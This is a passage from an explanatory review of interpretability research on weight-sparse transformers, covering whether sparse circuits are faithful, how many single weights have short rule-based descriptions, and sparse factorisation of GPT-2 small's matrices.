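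Predicting errors like these is much better evidence than a small circuit alone. The search for circuits rewards the right continuation, not agreement with the full network, so a circuit can score well by solving the task differently from the network. Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, replicated the main results and presented evidence that the circuits don't reflect the networks' true computations. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that fixing the rest of the network at its average is an imperfect test. They also chose the three circuits they studied by hand because those looked simple, and each took a researcher about a day.

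Sparse networks need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense ones of similar ability, for both training and use, and Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. For someone with an existing network, the more basic problem is that the sparse network is a different model. To connect the two, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse network alongside a fixed dense one, with learned maps that translate each network's internal vectors into the other's. When they changed the sparse network's signal for quote type and translated the change into the dense network, the dense network became much more likely to output the other type of quote. A similar test, on whether a line should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. These results show that the two networks share some information, but they do not show that the sparse circuit describes how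 the dense network decides.

### Rules for single weights

Small circuits for chosen tasks leave most of a sparse network undescribed. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, asked how many of such a network's non-zero weights have a short description that holds on ordinary text. They set a weight to zero, found the positions where this changed the predictions most, and asked a language model to write Python functions that pick them out. For example, the function for one weight checks whether the current token is "import" or "from".

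To score a function $f$, they removed the weight at every position except those where $f$ is true and calculated the recovery. Recovery is calculated like $R$ for installed programs, with the loss increase that remains in this test replacing the increase caused by the program. For example, if removing the weight everywhere raises the loss by 0.0004, and restoring it where $f$ is true reduces that increase to 0.0001, the recovery is 75%. They also tested restoring the weight only where $f$ is false. A function passed if it recovered at least 75% of the effect in the first test and at most 25% in the second, and was true at no more than half of all positions. Without that limit, a function that is always true would pass for every weight.

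The table shows the share of sampled non-zero weights for which the best of about 100 candidate functions passed. The strict test requires a reliably high average over ten further sets of text.

| Network | Text used to write the function | New text | Strict test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, trained on code | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, trained on stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, trained on stories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
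| Dense, trained on general text (Pythia 70M) | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The two networks trained on stories give the fairest comparison, because they have the same architecture and training text. Under the strict test, sparse training raised the share from 1.5% to 9.6%. On the original text, the shares were proportionally much closer, at 13.2% for the dense network and 21.4% for the sparse one, so the repeated tests greatly affect the comparison. Using a different language model to write the functions changed the shares by up to about 30 percentage points but did not change the order of the networks. The abstract's figure of 12 to 31% for sparse networks is higher than the strict results.

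Even in the best network, about 85% of the non-zero weights had no function that passed the strict test. Some of these weights may follow rules that the functions can't express, since nearly all the functions depend on one token and perhaps its neighbours. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim also stress that a function describes when a weight matters, not what it computes. A function that marks a weight as important at "import" doesn't specify which logits to raise there, so a collection of these functions couldn't run in place of the network.

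### Sparse factors for a dense model

In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) approximate each matrix $W$ in an existing dense network by a product $AB$ of two matrices with few non-zero entries. Each column of $A$, together with the matching row of $B$, forms a unit that reads from a few inputs and writes to a few outputs. They choose $A$ and $B$ to minimise the average of $\|hW - hAB\|^2$ over vectors $h$ recorded from the network, with a fixed limit on the number of non-zero entries.

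A comparison with exact SVD separates the effect of factorising from the effect of sparsity. For the output matrix of an MLP in GPT-2 small, SVD also gives units that read from the inputs and write to the outputs, and together they reproduce the matrix perfectly. But each unit connects to all 3,072 inputs and all 768 outputs. On four small language tasks, Yan and colleagues needed more connections to preserve the same behaviour with SVD units than with sparse ones. Splitting a matrix into rank-one pieces therefore doesn't make it easier to describe if every piece is dense.

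With a quarter as many non-zero entries as the original matrix, factors fitted to the weights alone had a relative weight error of 0.366, against 0.415 for factors fitted to recorded vectors. But the factors fitted to recorded vectors gave the lower loss. As with the low-rank translator, closeness to the original weights was a poor guide to behaviour.

Yan and colleagues then replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 small, using 26.8 million non-zero entries, about 68% fewer than the originals had. The loss was 3.90, and further training of the non-zero entries lowered it to 3.44. A network trained to be sparse from the start, with the same number of weights, had about the same loss, 3.45. The decomposition used 20.6 million tokens of text, less than 1% of the 2.9 billion that the sparse network needed.

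This greatly reduces how much sparsity hurts performance, but 26.8 million connections are still far too many to read, and only circuits for particular tasks are small. The extra training also optimized for predicting real text rather than reproducing GPT-2's outputs, so anyone who exports a program from the retrained factors must still compare it with the original GPT-2.
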